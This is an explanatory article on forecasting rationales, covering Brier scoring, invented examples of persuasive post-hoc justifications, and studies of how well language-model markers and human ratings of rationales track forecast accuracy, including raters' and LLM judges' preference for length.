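# Forecasting and advisory rationales that persuade graders without tracking accuracy

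## What is a forecasting rationale, and in what ways can it fail?

A forecasting rationale is the written explanation that a person or computer program offers for a forecast, such as why the chance of some event is 70% and not 40%. Intelligence analysts attach rationales to their estimates, investment analysts write them for the committees that decide on their proposals, and advisers include them with their recommendations. Much of what researchers know about rationales comes from forecasting tournaments, where people give probabilities for real events and the organisers later compare them with what happened. One of the largest collections comes from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament, a contest on geopolitical questions that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*,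 Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 55,463 rationales from this tournament, all at least ten words long, with a median of 35 words. A language model found some causal reasoning in 77% of them and some statistical reasoning in only 19%.

A rationale's grader is the person or language model that scores it. Persuasiveness is how much a rationale raises a grader's score, or a reader's belief in the forecast, whether or not the forecast is right. Accuracy is how close the forecast's probability came to what happened. A rationale is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the forecaster's judgment. If the forecaster reached the judgment some other way and then wrote reasons to support it, the rationale is a post-hoc justification.

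### Four answers to one question

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the central bank will cut its interest rate by the end of June. If the bank cuts, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecaster who knows nothing can get 0.25 whatever happens by always answering 50%.

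Now suppose that four people answer the question in March, and that in June the bank does cut. (The people, the bank and its history are all invented.)

- Irena answers 15%. She writes: "Inflation is still 3.4%. In thirty years the bank has cut only twice with inflation above 3%, and five of the nine committee members want to wait." In fact she told her clients in January that there would be no cut, and she would rather not change her story.
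- Tomas answers 85%. He writes: "Central banks like to give people good news before the summer." He copied the number from the futures market, where traders bet on interest rates, and wrote the sentence because the form had a box for it.
- Ruth answers 20%. She writes: "My brother-in-law works at a bank and he says no. I don't follow this myself." That is exactly how she arrived at 20%.
- Farid answers 80%. He writes: "Inflation has fallen five months running and unemployment is up half a point. In seven of nine earlier cases like this, the bank cut within a quarter." He too took his number from the futures market, and went looking for the history afterwards.

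Most graders would rank Irena and Farid far ahead of the other two. Irena's Brier score is 0.72, the worst of the four, so her rationale is persuasive but has no other merit. Tomas has the best score, 0.02, but his one-sentence rationale would convince nobody and played no part in his choice of 85%. Someone who picked advisers by their prose would have rejected his forecast. Ruth scores 0.64, and hers is the only faithful rationale because it honestly describes the method she used, although that method was bad.

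Farid is persuasive and scores 0.04, but his rationale is still a post-hoc justification. Even though he was right and his facts were true, that would matter to anyone who wanted to reuse his reasons. If unemployment fell back in April, a reader of his text would expect him to lower his forecast, but Farid would keep watching the futures market. A trainee would learn from the text to count historical cases, which is not where Farid's accuracy came from.

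Graders could not tell from the text that Irena and Farid had worked backwards. Checking that a rationale fits its number does not help much, because theirs fit well. The language model that Karvetski and colleagues used checked for that fit, among other things, and found it in nearly every rationale. A commenter on a widely read forum post about rationales suggests that readers who ask for reasons often want assurance that the forecaster did not reverse-engineer them from a conclusion already reached. Adding more text cannot provide that assurance, which requires evidence from outside the rationale. This is why researchers who test language models for faithfulness change the evidence given to the model and check whether its forecast changes.

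### One forecast and one forecaster

A single outcome is too noisy for Irena's 0.72 to show that she is a bad forecaster, or for Tomas's 0.02 to show that he is a good one. Suppose the true chance of a cut was 70%, meaning that the bank would cut in 70 of 100 situations like this one. A forecaster who says 70% has given the best possible answer, and a rival who says 90% is overconfident. But if the bank cuts, which happens 70% of the time, the rival scores 0.01 against the first forecaster's 0.09 and looks better. The rival does worse only when the bank holds, scoring 0.81 against 0.49.

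The better forecaster has the lower, and so better, expected score, 0.21 against the rival's 0.25, but the difference takes many questions to show. After ten independent questions of this kind, the overconfident rival is still ahead about 15% of the time and tied another 23%. After a hundred, the rival is ahead about 1% of the time.

For this reason researchers distinguish forecast-level accuracy, which is the accuracy of one forecast, from forecaster-level accuracy, which is one person's average over many questions. Karvetski and colleagues measure forecast-level accuracy by comparing each forecast with the local crowd, meaning the median of the preceding eleven forecasts from different people on the same question. They subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the crowd's, so a positive number means the forecaster did better. If the crowd said 60% and the forecaster said 70%, the result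 is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 if there is a cut and 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13 if there isn't. The subtraction removes some of the advantage of answering easy questions but doesn't correct for luck. In their sample, 43% of forecasts beat the local crowd, 48% did worse and the rest tied.

To measure accuracy at the forecaster level, researchers compare each person's Brier scores with everyone else's on the same questions and average the results over a tournament season, including only people who wrote rationales on at least ten questions. Averaging removes much of the luck, which is partly why any correlation between rationale quality and accuracy tends to look much larger for forecasters than for single forecasts. Forecaster-level accuracy is what a manager needs when deciding whom to hire, but a minister reading one memo needs to know whether that particular forecast is accurate, and luck affects single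 forecasts the most.

### Why anyone grades the reasons

If outcomes were quick and plentiful, an organisation could find its best forecasters by scoring their forecasts, without judging their rationales. Often it can't, most obviously because outcomes take too long to arrive. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes asking an AI system from the company FutureSearch how likely it is that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. After five minutes the system returned 7% and a page of reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's timetable leaves little room for trials and approval, people may not bother with a daily nasal spray for a mild illness, and nobody measures colds well enough to confirm the result. The rationale is clear and looks sensible, but nobody can compute the forecast's Brier score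 until 2040, and perhaps not even then if the system is right about how poorly colds are measured.

It is easier to establish how well such systems forecast in general, because contests use short-run questions that resolve within months. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on the contest's scale, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). But professionals took the top four places when the contest ranked people and AI systems individually.

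In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) consider forecasts about threats to humanity's survival, such as a war between great powers in the 2030s. They point out that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, when it is too late to act on the answers. Questions that resolve soon are easy to score but may have little bearing on the danger. Part of their remedy is to have strong forecasters predict one another's judgments, including judgments of how insightful an explanation is. This gives feedback within days, but only about what other good forecasters think. Karger and colleagues themselves advise treating it cautiously, as a proxy whose credibility depends on how well it predicts real outcomes.

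Some advice is never tested. If an adviser tells the central bank to hold its rate and the bank does, nobody sees what would have happened if it had cut. A successful warning is also hard to verify, because the disaster does not happen and an observer cannot easily tell whether the warning prevented it or it was never coming. In such cases, a grader may have only the rationale to judge.

Readers also want reasons for their own sake. Bare probabilities "win few hearts and minds", as Karger and colleagues put it, and people want to know what the numbers mean. Readers can also check reasons, by looking up whether inflation is 3.4% or noticing that Irena's history covers every period of high inflation while Farid's covers only periods when inflation was falling. Reasons help in combining forecasts as well, because they can show whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence, which the probabilities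 alone do not. Suppose two well-calibrated analysts each start from even odds and arrive at 70%. If they relied on the same report, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. If they had independent evidence, the odds multiply (7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9) and the combined estimate should be about 84%.

There is also a commercial motive for explaining forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes AI forecasters' ability to explain their reasoning as useful for persuading decision-makers to take the forecasts seriously. An explanation would also help persuade them to take a bad forecast seriously.

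### The case for valuing reasons above the number

Schwarz (2024), in *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often more valuable than their final probabilities, and that the way tournaments work wastes most of that value. Organisers need a lot of questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones, so nearly every tournament has thirty or more, and few people can spend ten hours on each. The best strategy is to get every answer roughly right and move on. Some top forecasters told Schwarz that they had spent more time preparing a public talk on one question than they spent on a typical tournament question with large prizes at stake. Tournaments therefore produce an accurate average and many comments of uneven quality.

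Schwarz wants published forecasts to contain facts with links to primary sources, reasons that have survived argument with an opponent, and models with numbers a reader can change. A small model for the central bank might put the chance that inflation drops below 3% by May at 60%, the chance of a rate cut if it does at 90%, and the chance of a cut if it doesn't at 30%. The overall chance of a cut is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. A reader who puts the chance of that drop in inflation at only 40% can change the first number and get 54%, which prose does not allow. A model also has some claim to faithfulness if the forecaster really took the answer from it, but a forecaster can instead choose the answer first and adjust the inputs until the model produces it.

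Schwarz has a commercial interest in his argument. His forum profile, under the name dschwarz, lists him as chief executive of FutureSearch, which sells forecasts that come with reasons and models, and the post also announces the company. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and he saw up close how tournaments run in his earlier job as chief technology officer of Metaculus. But his evidence is mostly his own experience with forecasters and clients. For instance, he reports that senior people glance at a chart of past accuracy, nod, and ask how they are supposed to use the forecast.

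Some readers disagreed with the post in its comments. One wrote that rationales take time to write, and that a number alone is enough when the forecaster has a good track record, as with weather forecasts. Numbers without reasons can also show people when opinion shifts, or where they disagree and should talk further. Schwarz conceded the point about shifts but doubted that the other uses did much more than satisfy curiosity. A campaign deciding where to advertise next, Schwarz argued, needs a model of how voters behave, not the odds of winning. The same commenter suspected that decision-makers ask for rationales partly because they distrust the numbers, and that with AI-generated rationales they would only distrust the text instead.

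The disagreement is sharpest over questions on which forecasters do badly. Schwarz cites average Brier scores on Metaculus of 0.182 for questions about AI, against 0.11 overall, and concludes that the case for concentrating on facts, reasons and models is even stronger where accuracy is low. This argument has some merit, since a poor forecast with a visible model at least gives the next person something to correct. But these are also the questions on which a reader has the least evidence that the forecaster's reasoning works. The reader can check the sources and redo the arithmetic, but it is much harder to check whether the model includes the factors that will decide the outcome. A grader who cannot check this may well judge the model by how convincing it sounds.

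## Do highly rated rationales come with more accurate forecasts?

Highly rated rationales do come with more accurate forecasts, but the link is weak for a single forecast and much stronger for a person's average over many. Researchers usually report this link as a correlation (r), which is 0 when grades and accuracy have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

### What top forecasters wrote

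Before language models made it practical to read thousands of rationales, researchers had to work from counts of words and phrases. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, an early manuscript of a study published in 2022, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used such counts to look for two habits.

One habit was using a comparison class, a group of similar past cases that suggests how often such things happen. In 2019 a tournament asked forecasters whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another began a comparison class by noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The other habit was dialectical complexity, which means taking opposing arguments seriously. Writers who do this tend to use words like "however", while those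 who list reasons for only one side tend to use words like "moreover".

To detect comparison classes, the researchers trained a classifier on 200 rationales, half of which contained one. The classifier relied on words such as "average", "last" and "year". An existing program scored complexity from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged each forecaster's scores over at least ten rationales and compared the averages with the forecaster's accuracy. Among 485 forecasters in the 2019 tournament, the correlation with accuracy was .18 for comparison classes, .20 for dialectical complexity and .12 for length. In the older Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, the correlations were .32 for comparison classes and .28 for dialectical complexity.

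Other verbal habits were not consistently related to accuracy across the two tournaments. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "seems" correlated with accuracy in 2019 (.17) but hardly at all in ACE (.03). Forecasters' own reports of their reasoning also predicted accuracy less well than their text did. In the last ACE season, they could tick a box to say that they had considered a comparison class. Ticking it correlated with accuracy at .15, compared with .33 for the classifier's scores on the same forecasters' rationales.

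These figures describe people, so a reader can't use them to judge whether to believe a particular forecast. Some of the correlation may also come from teamwork, which could have both improved the forecasts and changed the prose. The ACE organisers put some forecasters in teams, and put the best performers from earlier seasons, the superforecasters, in teams of their own. Both groups were more accurate than people working alone, and their rationales used more comparison classes and showed more dialectical complexity.

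### Sixty markers and one score

In the 2026 study, Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to read the rationales. The ACE data contained 424,764 rationales, but many were stock phrases from a menu ("Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times). They kept only the first rationale each person wrote on each yes-or-no question and dropped the very short ones, which left 55,463.

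They then defined sixty reasoning patterns, which they call explanation quality markers, and predicted in advance whether each would go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. For instance, they expected better forecasts from rationales that draw on past cases or data, a pattern they call Statistical Reasoning. They expected worse forecasts from rationales that reduce a complicated situation to a simple story, which they call Simplification Bias. They predicted neither for Causal Reasoning, because people find causal explanations easy to produce, whether right or wrong.

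OpenAI's GPT-4o received each rationale with the question, the rules for deciding the outcome, the date and the forecaster's probability, and scored every marker as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). In December 2013, for example, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-nation talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The forecaster wrote that time was running out and that Kim had not signalled any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. By the definitions, the remark about time should earn points for the Timing marker, and the pessimistic text should count as a good fit with the low probability. Scoring the whole collection cost about $400.

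To combine the sixty marker scores into one grade, the researchers dropped ten markers that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales and fed the other fifty into LASSO, a form of regression that gives useful variables a weight and sets the weights of the rest to zero. They divided the questions into five groups and predicted accuracy on each group using weights calculated from the other four, so a forecast's own outcome had no influence on its score. The score predicts how much better or worse the forecaster's Brier score will be than the local crowd's.

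Nineteen markers kept a nonzero weight in the model for single forecasts. The prediction starts at −0.045 because the average forecast in the sample was slightly less accurate than the crowd. A rationale one standard deviation above average for the fit between text and probability adds 0.023 to the prediction, and one equally far above average for Extreme Confidence subtracts 0.019. Some of the weights are hard to explain. Extreme Confidence covers claims that something will or won't happen, or is nearly certain, but a marker called Inevitable or Impossible covers very similar language and adds 0.011.

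The weights in this score were set using the accuracy of other forecasts, whereas a teacher marking essays decides beforehand how much each criterion is worth. The results therefore show how much a well-tuned grader can learn about accuracy from the markers. A reader who worked down the same list without these weights might do much worse.

The score correlated with accuracy at .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters. If scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, the higher-scoring of two rationales would come with the more accurate forecast about 56% of the time, and the higher-scoring of two forecasters would be the more accurate one about 67% of the time. A forecaster's past accuracy, where a record exists, is an even better guide. The researchers ran the same procedure on the older word-based measures, including the comparison-class classifier, and got correlations of .06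 and .39. The older methods were fairly good at telling forecasters apart but nearly useless for judging a single forecast. Length alone had a negligible correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts and a correlation of .24 with that of forecasters.

Karvetski and colleagues correctly predicted in advance the direction of 34 of the 36 markers that clearly correlated with forecasters' accuracy. One exception was Wallowing in Uncertainty, a marker for forecasters who complain that the situation is too complex to call. The researchers expected these forecasters to be less accurate, but they were slightly more accurate (r = .12).

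The score is better at finding bad forecasts than good ones, so an editor could use it to discard the worst forecasts, but it would be little help in choosing the best of the rest. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score, the average gap behind the crowd shrank by 0.09 between the lowest group and the third-lowest, from 0.13 to 0.04. The improvement was only 0.01 from the bottom to the top of the middle three groups, and 0.02 across the top three. The results for forecasters were less lopsided, with improvements of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08 standard deviations in the bottom, middle and top thirds.

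Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced correlations similar to GPT-4o's (.15 and .54, compared with .19 and .51), so these results don't depend on one language model. The scores on individual markers depend more on the prompt. When the prompt contained all sixty definitions, GPT-4o scored nearly every rationale in the collection as fitting its probability. When the researchers had it score a sample of 500 rationales on one marker at a time, it scored 497 of them as clear mismatches. The combined score can still predict accuracy because the prompt was the same for every rationale, but a single marker is a poor measure of how somebody reasoned.

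### Why single forecasts show so little

A correlation of .19 looks feeble, but luck affects single forecasts so much that even a perfect grader would get a low figure. Take again the forecaster who says 70% when the crowd says 60%, and who beats the crowd by 0.07 if the bank cuts its rate and loses by 0.13 if it doesn't. If the true chance of a cut is 70%, the forecaster is exactly right and the crowd is not, yet the average advantage is only

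0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

and the better forecaster scores worse than the crowd 30% of the time. The two possible results are 0.20 apart, which is twenty times the size of the advantage.

Suppose half of the forecasters say 70% on questions of this kind and the other half say 50%, and those who say 50% trail the crowd by 0.03 on average. A grader who could always tell the better forecasts from the worse ones would give every 70% forecast a high mark and every 50% forecast a low one. Those marks would correlate with the results of single forecasts at only .21. If each forecaster answered ten separate questions, the marks would correlate with the ten-question averages at .57.

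These numbers are invented, and their closeness to .19 and .51 is a coincidence, so they don't show that the markers are nearly perfect. Real forecasters often differ from the crowd by more than ten points, which makes differences in skill easier to see, so the ceiling on the correlation in the tournament is probably higher than .21. But there is still a ceiling, and a grade is unlikely to have a correlation near .8 with the accuracy of single yes-or-no forecasts.

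Averaging may not account for the whole jump from .19 to .51, because the two figures use different measures of accuracy. The measure for single forecasts uses only a person's first forecast on a question, while the measure for forecasters uses their daily scores until the question closes, so it also rewards people who update when the news changes. Part of the score may also simply reflect who was in a team. Teaming Agree, one of the markers with a large positive weight at the forecaster level, covers rationales that agree with a teammate's point, which someone working alone cannot write.

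Luck can hide differences between forecasters even after a whole tournament. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), seven language models forecast the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Their average Brier scores ranged only from 0.506 to 0.546, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 where always giving each of the three possible results a one-third chance would score 0.67. None of the 21 pairwise differences was statistically significant. The models gave very similar probabilities, so there may have been little difference in skill to find. Either way, someone who ranked the models by the quality of their explanations could not have used these results to check the ranking.

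### Raters who could not see the number

People also graded some of the ACE rationales. In the last season, the organisers showed selected rationales as tips to forecasters on a parallel platform, who had already made their own forecasts on the same questions. These forecasters rated each tip's usefulness from 1 to 5, according to how well it followed a checklist from the project's training course. The checklist covers comparison classes, relevant evidence, statistical models, the incentives of key players and several other items. The raters saw the rationale but not the accompanying probability.

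Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 of these rationales, each rated about eleven times. For the comparison, they calculated the marker weights from the first three seasons only, so that the score could not benefit from outcomes in the season under test. For single forecasts, the average human rating correlated with accuracy at .07 and the marker score at .23. Under the bell-curve assumption, a correlation of .07 means that the better-rated of two rationales comes with the more accurate forecast about 52% of the time.

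The ratings tracked accuracy much better when the researchers averaged them for each forecaster. Among the 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, the average ratings had a correlation of .40 with accuracy, against .50 for the markers, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .097). When the minimum was lowered to five rationales, the sample grew to 242 people, and the gap was slightly wider and less easily explained by chance (.36 against .48, p = .028).

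Ratings tracked the accuracy of individual forecasts almost only at the low end of the scale. Average accuracy improved by 0.05 from the lowest ninth of rationales to the third-lowest ninth. The researchers found no difference in accuracy between the lower and higher ends of the middle third of ratings, or between those of the top third. As far as these data show, a reader who has set aside the poorly rated rationales won't get more accurate forecasts by choosing an excellent rationale over a good one.

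Luck cannot explain the gap between the raters' .07 and the markers' .23, because both graded the same forecasts with the same outcomes. Disagreement among raters can't explain much of the gap either, since averaging eleven ratings removes a good deal of that disagreement.

The hidden probability is a more likely cause. Farid's rationale for the rate cut, for example, suits his forecast of 80%, but a rater who sees only the text would have to give it the same mark if the forecast were 97% or 30%. GPT-4o's prompt included the probability, and the fit between text and probability carried the largest weight in the main analysis. The model's scores may also reflect the probability itself, because very high and very low forecasts are penalized heavily when they turn out wrong. The researchers tried six variations of the prompt, but all of them included the probability, so the results can't show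 how much of the markers' lead comes from better reading of the text.

The markers also had the advantage of weights based on forecast accuracy in earlier seasons. The raters had to decide for themselves how much each checklist item counted, and they gave a lot of credit for features, such as length, that had little to do with accuracy.

### Newer questions and different raters

Karvetski and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from Team Dynamics, an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute on how group discussion affects forecasts. Its questions asked for quantities rather than the chance of an event, so forecasters gave a median and the values they thought the answer had a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below.

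The scoring rule penalizes each of these values by its weighted distance from the truth. If a forecaster gives 90, 100 and 110, and the answer turns out to be 120, the penalties are 0.25 × 30, 0.5 × 20 and 0.75 × 10, which average about 8.3. Errors on a price and a percentage aren't directly comparable, so the researchers converted the errors on each question into ranks, from 0 for the least accurate forecast to 1 for the most accurate.

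Other participants rated each rationale from 1 to 5, this time for how much it helped them update their own forecasts. The researchers removed very short rationales and those with fewer than three ratings, which left 42,809. They applied the marker weights from ACE to these rationales without refitting the weights.

| Rationales | Grade | Correlation per forecast | Correlation per forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
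| ACE, all four seasons | Markers | .19 | .51 |
| ACE, rated tips from the last season | Markers | .23 | .50 |
| ACE, rated tips from the last season | Human ratings | .07 | .40 |
| Team Dynamics | Markers | .16 | .46 |
| Team Dynamics | Human ratings | .19 | .33 |

The markers correlated with accuracy almost as strongly in Team Dynamics (.46) as in ACE (.51). GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it may have included the outcomes of the ACE questions, which concerned events between 2011 and 2015. It could not have included the outcomes in Team Dynamics, because those questions resolved in the summer of 2025. The Team Dynamics participants also wrote their rationales before they had any contact with a team, and the accuracy measure gave no credit for later updates. Knowledge of the outcomes, teamwork and diligent updating may all have contributed to the correlation in ACE, but the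 similar correlation without them suggests that they were not the main reason for it.

The human ratings changed more. For single forecasts, they tracked accuracy slightly better than the markers did, and they stayed informative at the top of the scale. In a field of a hundred forecasts, accuracy improved by about seven places across the bottom third of ratings and by about three places across each of the other two thirds. With the markers, there was almost no gain above the bottom third. ACE therefore doesn't show that people can't tell a good rationale from an excellent one.

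One possible reason is that the raters judged different things. In ACE they judged how well a rationale followed a checklist, and a forecaster can follow a checklist carefully and still be wrong. In Team Dynamics they judged whether a rationale helped them with a forecast they were about to revise, so they had more reason to ask whether it was true. The Team Dynamics raters may also have known more about the forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues don't report whether these raters saw the numerical forecasts, but even if they didn't, a rationale about a price or a percentage may well mention the figure its author expects.

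The rationales also differed, as the ACE tips were a selection and averaged 133 words, against 60 in the main collection. If the selection removed many of the obviously poor rationales, it removed the ones that raters were best at spotting. Luck in the outcomes may matter too, because a forecast of a quantity gets some credit for a near miss, while a yes-or-no event gives an all-or-nothing result. Less luck should have helped the markers as much as the raters, but the markers were applied to new questions with weights from old ones, whereas the raters could judge each new rationale on its merits.

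The raters' lead over the markers for single forecasts, .19 against .16, is too small to support a strong conclusion. It is statistically significant (p < .001), but the 42,809 forecasts cover only 24 questions, and a different outcome on any one question would have changed the accuracy of everyone who answered it. The markers could easily come out ahead on another 24 questions.

The markers were ahead again for whole forecasters, by .46 to .33. Averaging over a person's rationales cancels luck, but it also removes what raters noticed about a single argument, such as an arithmetic mistake, and leaves the writer's constant habits. If raters overvalue a habit, averaging will not correct them. The markers also benefited from a separate set of weights for this purpose, which the researchers had fitted to the average accuracy of ACE forecasters.

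An experiment could at least settle whether hiding the forecasts changes how the rationales are rated. Researchers would give the same rationales to two groups of raters, show the forecasts to only one group, and have a language model score the rationales with and without the forecasts.

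## What do raters reward in a rationale?

Raters reward length and facts above all, and their ratings are much easier to predict than accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues used the markers and length of each rationale to predict the average ratings of the 5,190 tips from the last ACE season. The predictions correlated at .74 with the actual ratings, whereas the marker score correlated at only .23 with the accuracy of the same forecasts. Luck accounts for part of that difference, because it affects a single outcome much more than an average of eleven ratings.

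### Length and facts

The researchers measured length by the square root of the word count, so each extra word counts slightly less than the one before. Length correlated at .62 with ratings but at −.03 with the accuracy of the same forecasts. Only the Fact Based marker, the opposite of a marker for vague generalities, correlated more strongly with ratings (.64).

In the formula that predicts the ratings, a rationale one standard deviation longer than average scores 0.18 points higher on the five-point scale. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fact Based adds 0.13 points, and the same increase in a marker for easily accessible news or data adds 0.08. No other marker changes the prediction by more than 0.04. The formula leaves out Extreme Confidence. It also leaves out Statistical Reasoning, although the checklist that raters had to apply includes both comparison classes and statistical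 models. This may be partly because Statistical Reasoning overlaps with Fact Based and other markers.

The organisers had partly asked for this, since the top mark was for "great integration" of a ten-item checklist and a longer text has room for more of the items. The raters had also already made their own forecasts, so a tip with an unfamiliar fact could be useful to them even if its writer's forecast was poor. People who write more do tend to be somewhat better forecasters, so a rater has some reason to take a long rationale as a sign of a diligent forecaster, but its length doesn't help in judging the forecast at hand.

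The checklist can't be the whole explanation, because length had much the same effect in Team Dynamics, where raters judged only how much a rationale helped them update. Length correlated with those ratings at .53, more than any marker did, and Fact Based came next at .43. Karvetski and colleagues also used the formula they had fitted to the ACE ratings to predict the Team Dynamics ratings. Its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at .54, hardly better than length alone. The two groups of raters seem to have shared little beyond a preference for longer rationales and whatever usually comes with length.

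Tomas, who copied his 85% from the futures market, would probably have earned a better mark for the same number if he had followed his one sentence about good news before the summer with the current inflation rate, the dates of the last six meetings and the names of the committee members.

### Right directions, wrong weights

Some of the features that raters reward are also found in rationales for more accurate forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues correlated length and each marker with the ratings, and also with the accuracy of single forecasts. The two sets of correlations correlated at .45. Raters tended to like concrete reasoning and attention to timing, which are associated with better forecasts, and to dislike gut feeling, oversimplification and one-sided evidence, which are associated with worse ones.

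But these features overlap. A rationale full of facts is usually longer and more concrete than one without them, so a simple correlation for Fact Based may reflect length or concreteness instead. To separate the features, the researchers ran two regressions, one predicting ratings and the other accuracy, using the same 51 predictors (50 markers plus length). Each weight shows how much the prediction changes when one feature rises by a standard deviation and the other 50 are held constant. The researchers then divided each weight by the sum of the absolute weights in its regression, giving shares that can be compared between the two.

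The features' shares in the ratings and their shares in accuracy correlated at only .06. Length had the largest share in the ratings and a small negative share in accuracy. Fact Based had a large share in the ratings but little in accuracy once the regression included the other features. Extreme Confidence had the largest share in accuracy, which was negative, and almost none in the ratings.

An invented example with three features shows how much harm wrong weights can do:

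| Feature | Weight in ratings | Weight in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.5 | 0 |
| Facts | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Extreme confidence | −0.1 | −0.7 |

These raters correctly treat facts as a good sign and extreme confidence as a bad one, but they penalize confidence too little and reward length, which does not predict accuracy. A rationale that is one standard deviation above average in length, factual content and certainty gets 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.8 from the raters, well above average, while its predicted accuracy is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, below average. A rationale that is one standard deviation below average on each feature gets −0.8 from the raters and +0.4 for predicted accuracy, so the raters prefer the rationale that is likely to be less accurate.

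The correlation of .06 probably overstates how badly the real raters did. The accuracy weights are noisy because they come from yes-or-no outcomes on 87 questions, and noise would push the correlation towards zero even if the raters' weights were good. The raters may not be at fault for the finding on Extreme Confidence either. GPT-4o saw the forecast when it scored that marker and the raters didn't, so a forecast of 99% may have raised the score in a way that no rater could have noticed. The checklist also had no item on overconfidence. The finding on length is more reliable, because counting words doesn't depend on a language model's judgment and the simple correlations point the same way.

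### How far raters agree with one another

Individual raters often disagreed. Karvetski and colleagues compared 850 pairs of raters who had each marked at least a hundred of the same rationales. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the five-point scale, the average kappa was .24 and the average correlation between two raters' marks was .33. Reducing the scale to a choice between "above 3" and "3 or below" lowered the kappa to .12. The raters then agreed on 68.6% of rationales, but that kappa implies they would have agreed on about 64% by chance alone.

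GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed much more closely when they scored the markers as present or absent, with a kappa of .56. But their task was easier, because whether a rationale cites statistics is a narrower question than whether it is useful. Two language models may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

Averaging makes the human ratings far more stable. If those 850 pairs are typical, the averages from two separate groups of eleven raters would correlate at about

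(11 × .33) / (1 + 10 × .33) = .84

So a second group would reproduce most of the first group's ranking, including its preference for longer rationales. By similar arithmetic, length should correlate with a single rater's marks at about .39, so it predicts those marks slightly better than another rater's marks do (.33). Adding more raters averages out their individual quirks but can't correct a preference that most of them share.

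### Why added detail can persuade

Longer rationales may appeal to raters partly because of the conjunction effect, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed event it contains. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another for the probability of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities.

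That can't be right, because every future that contains both events also contains the break in relations. Suppose the chance of an invasion is 2%, the chance of a break if there is an invasion is 40%, and the chance of a break without one is 1%. (These numbers are invented.) Then

invasion and break: 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%

break by any route: 0.8% + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 1.8%

The break alone is more than twice as likely as the invasion and the break together. But someone who hears only about the break has to think of a reason for it, and may not think of a good one. The invasion supplies a reason, and forecasters can easily answer "would an invasion lead to a break?" (40%) instead of estimating the chance of both events. People who see both options side by side might sometimes take "a break" to mean "a break without an invasion", but these forecasters can't have done so because each group saw only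 one option.

The same thing can happen with a rationale that tells a story. Suppose Farid had written that inflation would fall below 3% by May, that two committee members would then change sides, and that the bank would cut in June. If these steps have chances of 60%, 70% and 95%, each assuming the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 40%. That is well below the 66% that the small model of the central bank gave for a cut by any route. A reader impressed by how neatly the steps follow from one another may well put the chance of a cut above 66%.

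Detail lowers a story's probability only when it adds steps that must all happen. Noting that inflation has already fallen five months running adds no such step, because it is a fact. Describing a second, separate route to a rate cut should make the cut look more likely. A rater who simply rewards detail will reward all three kinds alike.

It is unclear whether the conjunction effect explains the ACE ratings. Tversky and Kahneman asked people for probabilities, whereas the ACE raters scored usefulness. Also, nobody has sorted the extra words in highly rated rationales into facts, alternatives and steps in a story.

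### Do language models share these tastes?

Some language models reward extra words, at least in a controlled test. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models fifty pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased grader should have called each pair a tie. Soumik scored each model by the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +.24. GPT-4o (−.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−.12) slightly favored the shorter answers, but with fifty pairs those two results could easily be due to chance.

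A much larger test found almost no correlation between models' verdicts and the difference in length between the answers they compared. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models, including several from early 2026, on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a standard test of chatbots. Every model's correlation was below .011. All five of Soumik's models were among the 21, so the contrast must come from the tests, not the choice of models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation was .001.

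I would expect a padded rationale to resemble Soumik's pairs more closely.

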